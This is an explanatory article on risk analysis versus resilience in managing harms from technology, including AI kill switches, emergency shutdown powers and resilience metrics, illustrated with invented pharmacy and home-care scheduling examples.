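# Resilience and risk analysis in managing AI harms, with kill switches and emergency plans

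## What do risk analysis and resilience mean?

Risk analysis and resilience are two approaches to managing the harm a technology can do. In risk analysis, an analyst estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then looks for ways to reduce the danger before harm occurs. Resilience is a system's ability to limit damage, keep essential services running and recover once harm has begun. Ecologists, engineers and disaster planners developed these ideas for forests, power grids and hurricanes, and policymakers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). The most debated resilience measures for AI are kill switches, which stop a system that is causing harm, and emergency plans, which set out who decides and who acts when a system fails.

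An invented example shows how the two approaches differ. A mail-order pharmacy uses an AI system to read scanned prescriptions and enter each dose into its dispensing software. On a Friday evening the supplier updates the system, and it starts missing the decimal point on one clinic's forms, so 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. By the time a pharmacist notices on Monday, some packets with the wrong dose are already in the post.

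A risk analyst would have done most of the work before the pharmacy bought the system, by asking which misreadings are possible, how often each occurs and how it would affect a patient. Suppose the system gets one dose in a thousand wrong in tests on old prescriptions, and the pharmacy handles 2,000 prescriptions a day. That makes two wrong doses a day. If a second program flags suspicious doses and catches nine errors in ten, about one wrong dose still gets through every five days. Analysts call this the residual risk, and the pharmacy has to decide whether to accept it or pay for another check. Because Friday's update changed the system after it was tested, this estimate may no longer hold.

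A resilience planner assumes that a Friday like this will come sooner or later. The planner asks how many hours would pass before anyone noticed, who may switch the system off at a weekend without first finding the director, and whether staff can type in the doses by hand, and for how long before the backlog endangers patients. *The Science and Practice of Resilience* (Linkov and Trump, 2019) summarises the planner's job as making a system perform as well as it can during a disruption and recover quickly from it. The planner does not have to predict the cause correctly, because a bad update, a power cut and a ransomware attack all leave the pharmacy needing some way to dispense medicines without its software.

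### The terms

Risk analysis consists of risk assessment, which estimates a risk, and risk management, which selects measures to reduce that risk to a level that is acceptable or worth the cost. In *Resilience*, a law-review article about governing new technologies, Marchant and Stevens (2017) say that risk analysis gives regulators a common measure for comparing dangers, which they need because they cannot eliminate all of them. Its main weakness is missing data. Analysts fill the gaps with assumptions, which can affect the result more than the data do. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates of the danger from dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, that differed by a factor of 1,600 even though they were based on the same experiments.

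Short (1990) recounts in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. For Knight, people can calculate risks and therefore insure against them, but under uncertainty they must decide without such figures. The pharmacy's one error in a thousand is a risk in this sense, while the chance that a supplier will some day ship an update that breaks the system on one clinic's forms is much closer to uncertainty.

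Precaution is a stricter way of acting before harm occurs. A precautionary regulator restricts an activity until someone has shown it to be safe enough, and would keep the prescription reader out of pharmacies until its supplier had done so. Marchant and Stevens complain that most advocates of precaution have resisted saying how much uncertainty should trigger a restriction or how much evidence should lift it. They also argue that precaution usually leaves out the benefits lost by going without the technology. Keeping the reader out of pharmacies would leave the work to people, who also misread decimal points when they are tired.

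Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes whoever is responsible pay for it. It doesn't require anyone to forecast the harm, and it compensates the injured, which neither risk analysis nor precaution does. But the injured have to prove what caused their injuries, and the company at fault may have gone bankrupt by the time they do.

The standard reference on resilience is a 2012 report on disasters by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Marchant and Stevens quote its definition of resilience as the capacity to "prepare and plan for, absorb, recover from, and more successfully adapt to adverse events". This definition covers preparation as well as recovery, which is one reason scholars dispute whether resilience is part of risk analysis or risk analysis is part of resilience. Marchant and Stevens treat the two as distinct and complementary.

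Resilience also differs from robustness, which means not failing in the first place. A prescription reader that copes with smudged ink and odd handwriting is robust. The pharmacy is resilient if it can keep supplying patients when the reader breaks down. Linkov and Trump contrast a system's hardness with its recovery. Conventional risk management tends towards hardening, in which the analyst finds the component that a particular threat would break and strengthens it. This works well against familiar threats but does little to help a system that has already failed.

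In practice, robustness and resilience are harder to separate than this suggests, because of the word "absorb". Marchant and Stevens measure a local electricity network's resilience in a severe storm by how few households lose power and how fast the company reconnects them. Stronger poles would improve the first measure, but they look very much like robustness. Linkov and Trump describe a middle course that engineers call graceful degradation, in which operators who cannot keep everything running protect the core of the service and let the rest lapse. The pharmacy might fill prescriptions for insulin and heart drugs by hand and delay those for skin creams. Planners call the service they must protect the "critical function" and measure loss and recovery against it.

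### From forests to disaster policy

The idea of resilience came into policy from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that other ecologists had treated as one. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience, in his sense, is the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the system's parts.

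His example was the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. Between outbreaks, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. When several unusually dry years come while the forest is full of mature fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators can eat it. It destroys much of the fir, until so many trees have died that its own numbers collapse. Spruce and birch, which suffer less, then regain ground, and young fir grows up among them. The forest is unstable in Holling's sense because its populations swing violently, but it is also highly resilient because those swings keep all the species in it.

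Holling found the opposite case in the Great Lakes. Fishing crews took large harvests of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for long periods before the populations suddenly dropped, and they showed no sign of returning to their old levels after the fishing eased. Holling warned that managers who aim for a maximum steady yield may make the system more stable but less resilient.

The word's meaning has shifted since. When planners praise a system for bouncing back quickly, they are praising what Holling would have counted, at least in part, as stability. The word still carries his idea that a system can be badly disrupted, change, and still serve its purpose. In *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, Lindseth traces the term from systems ecology to critical infrastructure protection and preparedness for public health emergencies. It spread partly through *Brittle Power*, a book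 in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and acknowledged their debt to Holling.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made resilience a position on risk policy. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. He defined resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (reprinted in Reason, 2007). His example of anticipation was forbidding the sale of a drug, and his example of resilience was a drug industry inventive enough to produce new medicines for new diseases. He thought that societies become safer through trial and error, and that regulators who demand trials without errors forgo the benefits that only trials can reveal. According to Short, however, Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict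 what is coming and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

In a review of the book, Short found the case strong but the conclusion overstated. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about who gets which, and people harmed by somebody else's error may not be consoled by a net benefit to society. Short also pointed out that public health has improved partly because of extensive monitoring, which might never have existed if governments had been as reluctant to act in advance as Wildavsky wished. This second objection is harder for advocates of resilience to answer, because people can respond quickly only to harm they detect, and somebody has to build the means of detection beforehand.

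Disasters then brought the idea into official planning. Marchant and Stevens say it rose rapidly in the decade before their article, and they single out Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 earthquake. Governments cannot prevent hurricanes or earthquakes, so attention moved to reducing the damage and speeding up the recovery. Lodge (2009) used Wildavsky's terms to describe the choice between anticipation and resilience in managing natural disasters. Anticipation covers decisions such as how extensive the defences should be, and resilience covers the handling of the event and its aftermath.

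Fukushima also showed a drawback of focusing only on prevention. Robots that could enter areas too radioactive for people would have been useful there. According to Marchant and Stevens, the Japanese nuclear industry had apparently not developed and stockpiled them because it worried that the public would see them as a sign that a safety failure was possible.

Technological failures widened the field further. In 2003 the failure of a single alarm processor grew into a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States. Such cascading failures are now a main concern for resilience planners. The OECD chapter *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats* lists AI and digitalisation among the sources of risk that traditional tools handle poorly.

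### The grid of four tools

Marchant and Stevens arrange risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience in a grid. One axis is whether a tool works ex ante, before harm occurs, or ex post, after it has begun. The other is whether the tool is permissive or prohibitive towards the technology. A permissive tool lets people go ahead and deals with problems as they are found or foreseen, while a prohibitive tool holds people back or penalises them. Each cell includes an example for which its tool might predominate.

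| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| **Ex post** | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an accident with a self-driving car) |

Examples show how Marchant and Stevens sort risks. Laboratories can test a new chemical on cells and animals and estimate its danger reasonably well, so regulators can manage it by risk analysis. An engineered flu virus that escapes might cause an irreversible catastrophe, so Marchant and Stevens want the tightest precautions if the research goes ahead at all. After a car crash the injury is done, and the victim needs compensation. In 2017 they assigned AI to resilience because they saw its gravest dangers as "diffuse and distant".

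"Prohibitive" is an odd word for liability. Marchant and Stevens count it as a merit of liability that it does not suppress products that turn out to be harmless, and they choose it for self-driving cars partly to avoid impeding them. The grid's time axis is more reliable. The cells are also not mutually exclusive, since most real decisions combine the tools, and the strength of one affects the need for another. For example, a pharmacy that can detect a bad dose within an hour and recall the packet has less reason to reject the prescription reader altogether.

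### Why a kill switch counts as resilience

Marchant and Stevens place kill switches in the lower row of the grid, even though engineers have to install them before anything goes wrong. They classify a tool by when it takes effect, and a kill switch does nothing until the system malfunctions. They call such preparations "resilience by design" and put monitoring programmes and backup systems in the same class. A pre-launch test belongs in the upper row because it is finished by the time the system goes into service.

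The article's clearest illustrations come from biology. Researchers have tried to give engineered bacteria a "suicide gene" that kills them if they escape from a contained site or outlive their purpose. The gene is in place from the start but acts only after the escape. At the time of the article, nobody had shown that such genes work reliably outside the laboratory. The example also shows that "ex post" has to mean after the malfunction, not necessarily after an injury. If the pharmacist stops the prescription reader before the first wrong packet leaves the building, nobody is hurt, but the switch still counts as a resilience measure because something had already gone wrong.

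In popular use, "kill switch" can mean either a shutdown capability or a shutdown order. A shutdown capability is a developer's or operator's technical ability to slow, restrict, suspend or stop an AI system. A shutdown order is a government's legal command to use that ability. Marchant and Stevens list the two separately in their catalogue of resilience tools, with kill switches as features that designers build into a product, and emergency authority and product recall as powers of public agencies.

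The ability to shut something down and the legal power to order a shutdown can each exist without the other. The US Food and Drug Administration originally had strong powers to keep a medicine off the market but weak powers to remove one. Manufacturers could stop selling a dangerous product, but the agency usually had to name the product publicly and hope that they would. Later statutes gave the agency more power to compel them. Speed also matters. Many major American regulations take six to eight years to make, so an agency that has to write a new rule before it can act cannot order a shutdown quickly enough in an emergency.

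The opposite gap can occur in the pharmacy. Suppose a regulator validly orders it to stop using the prescription reader that afternoon, but the supplier has built the reader so deeply into the dispensing software that nobody at the pharmacy can turn it off separately. The pharmacy can then obey the order only by closing.

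## How does each approach deal with the same failure?

Closing the pharmacy would stop the wrong doses but leave patients without their medicines. Anyone choosing between safety measures has to count such losses, which risk analysts and resilience planners do differently. A second invented example, with simpler numbers, shows the difference more clearly.

A home-care agency uses an AI service to assign nurses to patients' visits. The service fails once every two years on average. Each failure immediately removes 80% of its function, so that only one visit in five gets a usable assignment, and the service then recovers evenly over ten days. The average loss over those ten days is 40%, so each failure loses four function-days, the equivalent of four full days without any service. The agency's engineers have foreseen the causes of half the failures, such as a faulty update from the supplier,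 but nobody has thought of the causes of the rest.

### Risk analysis: scenarios, likelihoods and losses

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) formalizes the risk analyst's three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The analyst lists every scenario with its probability and damage. The paper calls each entry a triplet and defines the risk as the complete set of triplets.

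The most common summary of such a list is the expected loss, which the analyst finds by multiplying each scenario's likelihood by its damage and adding up the results. For the agency, this is 0.5 failures a year times four function-days, or two function-days a year.

Many analysts split the likelihood into threat and vulnerability. In *State of the Science and Practice in Resilience Analytics*, Linkov, Horton and Evangelakis (2024) trace the change from the 1970s, when risk meant probability times consequence, to the 1980s, when it became threat times vulnerability times consequence. Suppose five disturbances a year reach the scheduling service and one in ten brings it down. The threat is then 5, the vulnerability 0.1 and the consequence four function-days, which again makes two function-days a year. With the longer formula, the agency can see three ways to lower the risk: ask the supplier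 for fewer untested updates, make the service better at surviving them, or reduce the damage when it fails.

Kaplan and Garrick think that multiplying probability by damage discards too much information. It treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal, though they say the two are "clearly not the same thing at all". The agency, for instance, never loses exactly two function-days in a year. If failures arrive at random, it has none in about six years out of ten and loses at least four function-days in each of the other years. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer a risk curve, which shows, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. An analyst who is unsure of the curve should draw a family of curves, each with a level of confidence.

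Kaplan and Garrick also answered the complaint that no list of scenarios is ever complete, which critics had made about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. They agreed that the list is always incomplete, but pointed out that the same is true of an analysis of whatever people would build instead of reactors. They proposed adding a category called "other" for everything the analyst has not thought of. Its frequency would be estimated with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, using the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet.

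Suppose the agency's analyst starts by giving equal probability to two rates of unforeseen failure, 0.25 a year and one a year, and two years then pass without a failure. The chance of no failures in two years is 61% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher, so she should now give the higher rate a probability of about 18%, down from 50%. A more pessimistic colleague who started by giving the higher rate a probability of 90% would lower it to 67%. The theorem limits how they can revise their guesses, but two years of data are too few to bring them to agreement.

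### Resilience: the curve of critical function

A resilience planner assumes the failure happens and tracks how the service performs during and after it. *Changing the resilience paradigm* (Linkov, Bridges and Creutzig, 2014) plots this as a curve of the system's critical function over time. The curve passes through the stages in the National Academies' definition of resilience: plan, absorb, recover and adapt.

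While the agency is planning, the line stays at its normal level. Linkov and Trump say the agency should use this period to watch for early signs of trouble and find out which other systems would fail if this one did. When the failure comes, the line drops, and how far depends on how much disruption the service can absorb. During recovery, the line climbs as staff restore the service. Adaptation covers what the agency changes afterwards so that a similar failure does less damage. Linkov and Trump consider recovery and adaptation the main things resilience adds to risk management.

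Ganin, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Operational resilience*, turned the curve into a number. They write critical function as *K*, which runs from 0 (nothing works) to 1 (everything works). The people who depend on the system decide what counts. *K* might be the share of a network's parts that are working, or the flow through it as a share of the maximum. They can also weight the parts, so that in the agency's case an insulin injection counts for more than help with the shopping. Resilience, *R*, is then:

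*R* = area under the actual curve of *K* ÷ area under the normal curve

If they are considering several possible failures, they average the actual areas. They also define robustness as the lowest point that *K* reaches.

For the agency, *K* falls to 0.2, so its robustness is 0.2. The gap between the normal and actual lines is a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.8 × 10, or four function-days again. *R* is 0.6 over the ten days of the failure and 0.989 over a year with one such failure. Both figures are correct, so a resilience score means little unless its author also states the period. Ganin and colleagues let the system's stakeholders set this period, or take it from the average time between adverse events.

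The area also doesn't distinguish short, deep failures from long, shallow ones. Each failure loses two function-days whether the agency halves the recovery time to five days or keeps the ten days and halves the drop to 40%, but patients might not find these equally good. Linkov (2026), in *Science and Practice of Resilience Quantification*, pairs the area with a count of the days a system spends above some threshold. Suppose the agency can cover its urgent visits only while the service works at 50% or better. Each failure now leaves the service below that level for almost four days. Faster recovery would cut this to just under two days, and with the shallower drop the service would never fall below 50%.

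A smooth climb back to normal is also a simplification. Linkov warns that a system may never fully recover, and that a second event can strike before it has recovered from the first, as Hurricane Rita did in 2005, less than four weeks after Katrina. If the scheduling service failed again on day five, when it is back to only 60%, the second failure would start from that level, and adding up separate triangles would no longer give the right answer.

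### Prevention and a fallback compared

The agency can afford one improvement. It could pay engineers to remove every foreseen cause of failure, which would cut the failure rate from 0.5 to 0.25 a year. Or it could keep a fallback, such as an older scheduling program and a few trained dispatchers, which would not change the failure rate but would halve the drop in function from 80% to 40%. Prevention would leave 0.25 failures a year with four function-days lost in each, and the fallback would leave 0.5 failures a year with two lost in each. Either way, the agency would lose one function-day a year, half of what it loses now.

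Now suppose unforeseen failures occur once a year instead of the 0.25 times the analyst estimated. Including the foreseen failures, there are now 1.25 failures a year, and an agency that did nothing would lose five function-days. Prevention removes the foreseen failures and reduces the loss to four function-days, while the fallback reduces it to 2.5.

| Function-days lost per year | As estimated | Unforeseen failures once a year | As estimated, plus a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent loss |
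|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Remove foreseen causes | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Add a fallback | 1 | 2.5 | 12 |

The fallback halves the loss however often the service fails and whatever the cause. Prevention halved the loss in the first column only because the engineers had foreseen exactly half of the failures, and in the second column it cuts the loss by a fifth. With these numbers, prevention is better than the fallback only when foreseen failures outnumber unforeseen ones. If the analyst had erred in the other direction and unforeseen failures occurred only 0.1 times a year, prevention would have left a loss of 0.4 function-days and the fallback 0.7.

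The example favors the fallback by assuming that it always works. If the dispatchers take over only half the time, the average failure results in three lost function-days. The expected loss with the fallback is then 1.5 function-days on the original estimate, which is worse than prevention, and 3.75 on the revised one, which is barely better.

Ganin and colleagues found something similar in computer simulations of a supply network with 1,000 nodes in four levels. When they disabled ten nodes in the top level and let switches to a spare supplier succeed only a quarter of the time, function fell to 0.4 and *R* to 0.728. Adding spare suppliers by raising the redundancy setting from 10% to 20% made no difference to resilience once switches succeeded more than 30% of the time. Recovery time affected resilience more than extra redundancy did, especially when switching was unreliable. The network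 was synthetic, so its figures don't carry over to a real service, but they are a reason to ask, before buying a second backup, how reliably and quickly people can switch to the first.

Ganin and colleagues also argue that a resilience score should leave out the probability of the event. Other analysts had weighted each possible failure by its likelihood, but Ganin and colleagues choose a class of damage, such as four or five nodes losing 40% to 50% of their function, and ask how the system copes with it. This spares the planner a probability estimate that may be worthless. But the agency still needs that estimate to decide how much to spend, because a fallback that saves two function-days per failure is worth far more if the service fails every month than if it fails once in twenty years.

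### A failure with no recovery

So far every failure has ended after ten days. Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a failure that never ends, because it destroys the agency's records and its fallback along with the main service. If the agency would otherwise have used the service for another 30 years, it loses 10,950 function-days in such a failure. The expected loss is therefore about 11 function-days a year, more than five times that from all the ordinary failures together.

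The fallback doesn't reduce these 11 function-days, because the same event destroys it. Removing the foreseen causes of ordinary failures doesn't help either, unless one of them could also cause the permanent loss. Halving the chance of permanent loss would save about 5.5 function-days a year, more than the agency would gain by eliminating ordinary failures. On the resilience curve, the line drops and stays down, so planners have no recovery to speed up. Arguments for putting prevention first in AI policy rely heavily on harms of this kind.

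But the figure of 11 is much less reliable than the figure of 2. It depends on the 30-year horizon, and would be under 4 with a horizon of ten years. It also depends on the 0.1% rate, which the agency has no good way to check. At that rate, there is a 97% chance of getting through 30 years without a permanent loss. If the true rate were ten times lower, the chance would be 99.7%, so thirty years without a loss would be almost no evidence for one rate over the other. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages also applies most strongly here, because in any year an agency loses either nothing or everything to this scenario, never 11 function-days.

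### Preparing without knowing the cause

The fallback did well in the second column of the table because it did not require anyone to foresee the cause. In *Threat-agnostic resilience*, Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues (2025) base their method on this advantage. They define threat-agnostic resilience as a system's ability to maintain its critical functions whatever the threat. They use the 2021 Texas power crisis to show what planning for one hazard at a time can miss. Extreme cold hit gas supplies and electricity generation together, and each depended on the other.

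Resilience analysts look for five characteristics in a system. Modularity means its parts separate cleanly, so the agency could replace the scheduling model without rebuilding its patient records. A system is distributed if no single centre controls it, and the agency could achieve this by letting each branch make its own assignments. Redundancy means having spare components that do the same job, and diversity means having components that differ. Plasticity is the ability to reorganise under pressure, for instance by moving office staff on to the telephones.

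Redundancy, such as a second copy of the same model on another server, protects the agency if one server breaks. But a strangely formatted patient list that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too. The older program and the human dispatchers add diversity, which makes them a safer fallback because they are less likely to fail on the same input.

Trump and colleagues suggest ways to quantify these characteristics. Many come from network science, such as measures of how far a system depends on a few central nodes. They concede that such measures describe the structure of an undisturbed system and may miss how its parts affect one another during a disruption, so they turn to stress testing to study those effects.

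Stress testing began in medicine and materials science, and banks and nuclear plants adopted it later. Testers usually raise the load on a system and see which components fail. The 2022 review article *Resilience stress testing for critical infrastructure* argues that they should also measure how a disruption affects the system's ability to recover and adapt. The agency could do this by switching the scheduling service off one Monday morning, with supervisors ready to step in, and recording every hour how many visits have a nurse until the number returns to normal. It could repeat the exercise with the telephones down as well, or with the service running but producing bad assignments. Each run yields a curve of staffed visits over time, and the agency can compare curves from before and after it makes a change.

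Linkov divides the analysis into three tiers so that planners don't start with the most expensive one. They first identify the critical functions and main risks, then add the connections between systems and choose what to measure, and finally model individual assets in detail. The connections can account for most of the estimated loss. For example, the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge also blocked the city's port. In a simulation of the collapse, he puts the loss to GDP at $234 million from the bridge closure alone and $1.561 billion with the port closed too, nearly seven times as much.

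No test is completely agnostic about the threat, though. Testers can leave out why the scheduling service went down, but they must decide what else goes down with it and for how long. Partly for this reason, the approach in *Stress-testing the resilience of critical infrastructures exposed to polycrises* uses indicators for the threat as well as the asset. It also checks how well a system functions during extreme events. If the agency only rehearses losing its scheduling software, it may not discover that the dispatchers' fallback runs on the same internet connection.

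### Measuring either quantity for AI

The agency's failure rate of 0.5 a year was given, but a real agency would have to estimate it, which is difficult for an AI service. At one failure every two years, observing five failures takes a decade. In that time the supplier may have replaced the underlying model many times, so the record would describe a series of different systems. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which people measure by repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief. They say that an analyst with too little data has no choice but to use probability. The agency can always write down a number on that basis, but the number may mostly reflect the analyst's starting guess.

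Laboratory tests can replace some of the missing record. Linkov and colleagues outline a test of an AI driving system in which testers disturb the camera image with noise, rotation or stickers, or change the weather in a simulator. They define resilience as the change in driving performance relative to the disturbance. The test is quick to repeat whenever the model changes, but it measures only how far performance drops. Recovery time depends on people and contracts as much as on the model, and the agency can learn it only from real failures or drills.

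Recovery may also take longer than it seems. Ganin and colleagues, who applied their method to Linux software packages, note that a web server may restart soon after an attack while the databases behind it still hold corrupted data that somebody has to check. Similarly, if a scheduling model spent a day entering wrong visits in the calendar, the agency could have it running again within the hour and still need a week to find the patients nobody visited.

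The vertical axis is the hardest part to measure. An AI service can keep producing assignments at its normal speed while many of them are wrong, so a dashboard that counts assignments will show full function throughout the failure. To draw the true curve, the agency needs an independent check on quality, such as a dispatcher's review of a daily sample. Linkov and Trump found that practitioners in different fields define and measure resilience differently, so the agency has no common standard to borrow.

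It also matters whose function the planner measures. If the scheduling service starts sending nurses to the wrong addresses, switching it off drops its own performance curve to zero, and a score based on that curve would count the shutdown as a disaster. But the agency's critical function is getting nurses to patients, which may improve as soon as the service is off.

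## Is resilience part of risk analysis, or risk analysis part of resilience?

The home-care agency could record its fallback as risk reduction or as resilience. The dispatchers would do the same work either way, but specialists disagree about which heading is right and whether an organisation needs both. The *IRGC resource guide on resilience* (Florin and Linkov, 2016) contains 47 papers gathered for the International Risk Governance Center (IRGC) in Lausanne. In the opening paper, Igor Linkov, Benjamin Trump and Cate Fox-Lent report four views among risk managers: resilience is part of risk, risk is part of resilience, the two complement each other, or the two are opposed.

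### Recovery as part of risk

Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger, places resilience inside risk. Aven and Thekdi (2018), in *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, describe risk with three letters: *A* for the events that may occur, *C* for their consequences and *U* for the uncertainty about both. They then divide it in two:

*Risk* = (*A*, *C*, *U*) = (*A*, *U*) + (*C*, *U* | *A*)

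The term (*A*, *U*) covers the possible events and the uncertainty about whether they will happen. The term (*C*, *U* | *A*) covers the consequences and the uncertainty about them, given that an event has occurred (the vertical bar means "given"). The plus sign means only that the analyst considers the two terms together. Aven and Thekdi label the second term "resilience" and conclude that resilience analysis is part of risk analysis.

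The agency's figures support them, since halving the recovery time would halve the yearly risk without making failures rarer or the initial drop smaller. An analyst who ignored recovery would have to assign the same risk to an hour-long outage and a year-long one if both began with the same 80% drop.

The resilience researchers Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent equate risk with the decline immediately after an event, and say that resilience adds recovery and adaptation. Aven (2021), in *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and Resilience*, objects that this conflicts with everyday speech, common practice in risk assessment and current risk science. A patient who asks about the risks of a knee operation, for example, usually wants to hear about the months on crutches too. Linkov and his co-authors concede that a traditional risk analysis can include the probability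 that a system recovers by a certain time, though they say this is not usually its main concern.

However, Aven and Thekdi conclude more from their formula than it proves. A system's ability to recover helps determine how much risk it runs, but it doesn't follow that everyone who works on recovery is doing risk analysis. A car's brakes help determine the risk of a crash, but the engineers who design them are not accident statisticians. Aven and Thekdi move from a property of a system to a method of studying it, which is a common slip in the field. For example, one sentence in the preface to IRGC's *Resource guide on resilience (vol. 2)* (2018) describes resilience as a property of systems, a dynamic process and a tool for risk managers. Aven and Thekdi are more careful when they explain the formula, where they call the bracket containing the consequences a conditional risk that resilience,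 or the lack of it, produces.

Aven and Thekdi also use "risk analysis" very broadly. Following the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, they include risk assessment, communication, management and policy. A risk manager can act on assessments, take precautions against what the assessments may have missed, or consult the people who bear the risk, and Aven and Thekdi count resilience among the precautions. If risk analysis covers everything people do about danger, it includes resilience by definition. Linkov and his co-authors usually use the term only for the assessment of particular threats, so the disagreement is partly about what "risk analysis" means.

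### Risk assessment as a step towards resilience

The definition of resilience in the National Academies' *Disaster Resilience* (2012) begins with preparing and planning, and planners can hardly prepare without some idea of what they are preparing for. The report presents understanding and managing risk as essential steps towards resilience. *Conceptualizing Risk and Unit Resilience in a Military Context* (2018) takes the same approach. It defines a military unit's resilience as its ability to prepare for, respond to and recover from adverse events, and includes dealing with risk and threat in the preparation. IRGC itself holds that resilience strategies work only if they rely on sound risk assessment.

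Aven and Thekdi make some of the best arguments for this view, although they want to treat resilience as part of risk. They argue, for example, that people can strengthen their immune systems without thinking about any particular disease, but doctors who study why certain infections occur can find more effective measures. They say it would be "an extremely poor policy" to rely on resilience alone.

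They also argue that managers need a rough idea of which events are likely before they pay to make a system more resilient. A system may cope well with one kind of event and badly with another, and better resilience to something that almost never happens may barely reduce the overall risk. The agency, for instance, could rehearse for a telephone failure or for a flood at its head office, but it cannot choose sensibly between them without knowing roughly how often each occurs.

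A rough idea requires much less than a full list of threats and their probabilities, though. Aven and Thekdi recommend broad, qualitative assessments in which analysts separate known from unknown types of event, look for possible surprises and judge how strong the knowledge behind each estimate is. They also accept that a manager can add redundancy to a system without assessing any particular event.

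Resilience can be part of risk and risk can be part of resilience, because "part" means something different in each claim. Resilience is part of risk because it affects how bad the consequences are, and risk assessment is part of resilience because planners do it early in their work. The agency's manager could accept both statements without changing any decision.

In their *Concluding Remarks to the IRGC Resource Guide on Resilience*, Florin and Linkov say that planners can start with either resilience or risk assessment. A community exposed to rare but severe storms might begin by building resilience. Another organisation might begin with a risk assessment, find that it cannot avoid the risk or reduce it enough by routine measures, and then turn to resilience.

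Aven and Thekdi also define resilience differently from Ganin and colleagues, which could have practical effects if a regulator wrote the term into a rule. Aven and Thekdi say that a system may still count as resilient if the event it cannot cope with is improbable, but Ganin and colleagues leave probability out of their resilience score. The agency has no way to recover from the permanent loss of its records, which has a 0.1% chance each year. Aven and Thekdi could still call the agency resilient, while its score for that event under Ganin and colleagues' method would be zero. If the regulator required "resilience" without defining it, the agency could choose whichever test it passed.

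### Two methods for different conditions

Writing after the Fukushima accident, Hurricane Katrina and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Park, Seager and colleagues (2013) described resilience analysis as different from risk analysis but complementary to it (*Integrating Risk and Resilience Approaches to Catastrophe Management in Engineering Systems*). Marchant and Stevens take the same position. This modest claim helps a decision-maker only if someone also explains when to use each method.

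*An Introduction to 2nd Volume of the Resource Guide on Resilience* (Linkov, Florin and Trump, 2018) calls risk assessment the "gold standard" when data are plentiful, the system is fairly simple and the threats are well understood, such as in aircraft inspections and bridge maintenance. When one of these conditions fails, resilience methods can make up for some of what risk assessment misses. By this rule, the agency would use risk assessment to budget for car repairs, because it has years of records on breakdowns. It has no comparable record for the scheduling model, so it would put more effort into being able to work without the model.

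Their own example is coastal defence. Preparing every mile of coastline for a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, would be ruinously expensive, so they advise planners to find the components whose loss would most damage the whole system, and to protect them or give them backups. This is sensible, but it relies on risk analysis more than it appears to, because it requires judgements of likelihood and consequence. A planner who leaves some miles undefended has judged that the strongest storms are unlikely to hit any one of them, or that the damage there would be tolerable.

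Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent also say that conventional risk analysis has a poor record with rare disasters, because analysts often dismiss them as too unlikely to spend money on. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, agrees that this happens. But in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015), he argues that analysts who ignore unlikely catastrophes, or who study one component at a time, are applying risk analysis badly. He finds the same faults in some resilience work.

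Baum is right that the mathematics of risk can cover rare events and slow recoveries. But organisations have to work with the analysts they can get. If those analysts routinely stop at the moment of failure, a second team that starts there will find things they missed, even if a perfect risk analyst would have found them too. We would have to study how organisations behave to learn how often this happens, and refining the definitions would not tell us.

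### Replacing risk with resilience

A stronger position is that resilience should replace risk analysis. Aven and Thekdi note that many organisations and scientists, as well as former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, have called for a shift from risk to resilience, largely because of climate change. In *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience*, Aven (2019) asks whether they want to replace risk analysis or only to give resilience more weight. He thinks only the second reading makes sense. People with limited resources still need risk analysis, in the broad sense, to balance one concern against another.

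The best argument for replacing risk analysis with resilience concerns unknown threats. Marchant and Stevens quote Linkov and colleagues, who write in an article on lessons from Venice that when a threat is unknown or misperceived, "risk assessment is impossible and risk management is futile". The review *High impact low probability events* (2026) argues more mildly that traditional risk management is not enough by itself, because rare disasters often have no clear precursors, and that resilience adds preparation that doesn't depend on the particular hazard.

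Baum also uses Venice but draws a different lesson from it. During the Black Death, the Venetians knew nothing of bacteria, but they could see that something was spreading a disease that killed many people, so they quarantined incoming ships. Baum says this counts as both risk management and resilience management. The quarantine was preventive because it kept infection out, and it did not depend on identifying the cause, which is the advantage resilience planners claim for their methods.

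Baum thinks threats are rarely as unknown as the argument for replacement requires. He says that if people had no information at all about a threat, they could do neither risk analysis nor resilience analysis. This seems to contradict Aven and Thekdi's point that a manager can add redundancy without assessing any event, but both can be right. The agency can install a backup without naming a threat, but it cannot tell whether the backup will help unless it knows something about what a threat might destroy, such as an internet connection that the backup shares with the main system.

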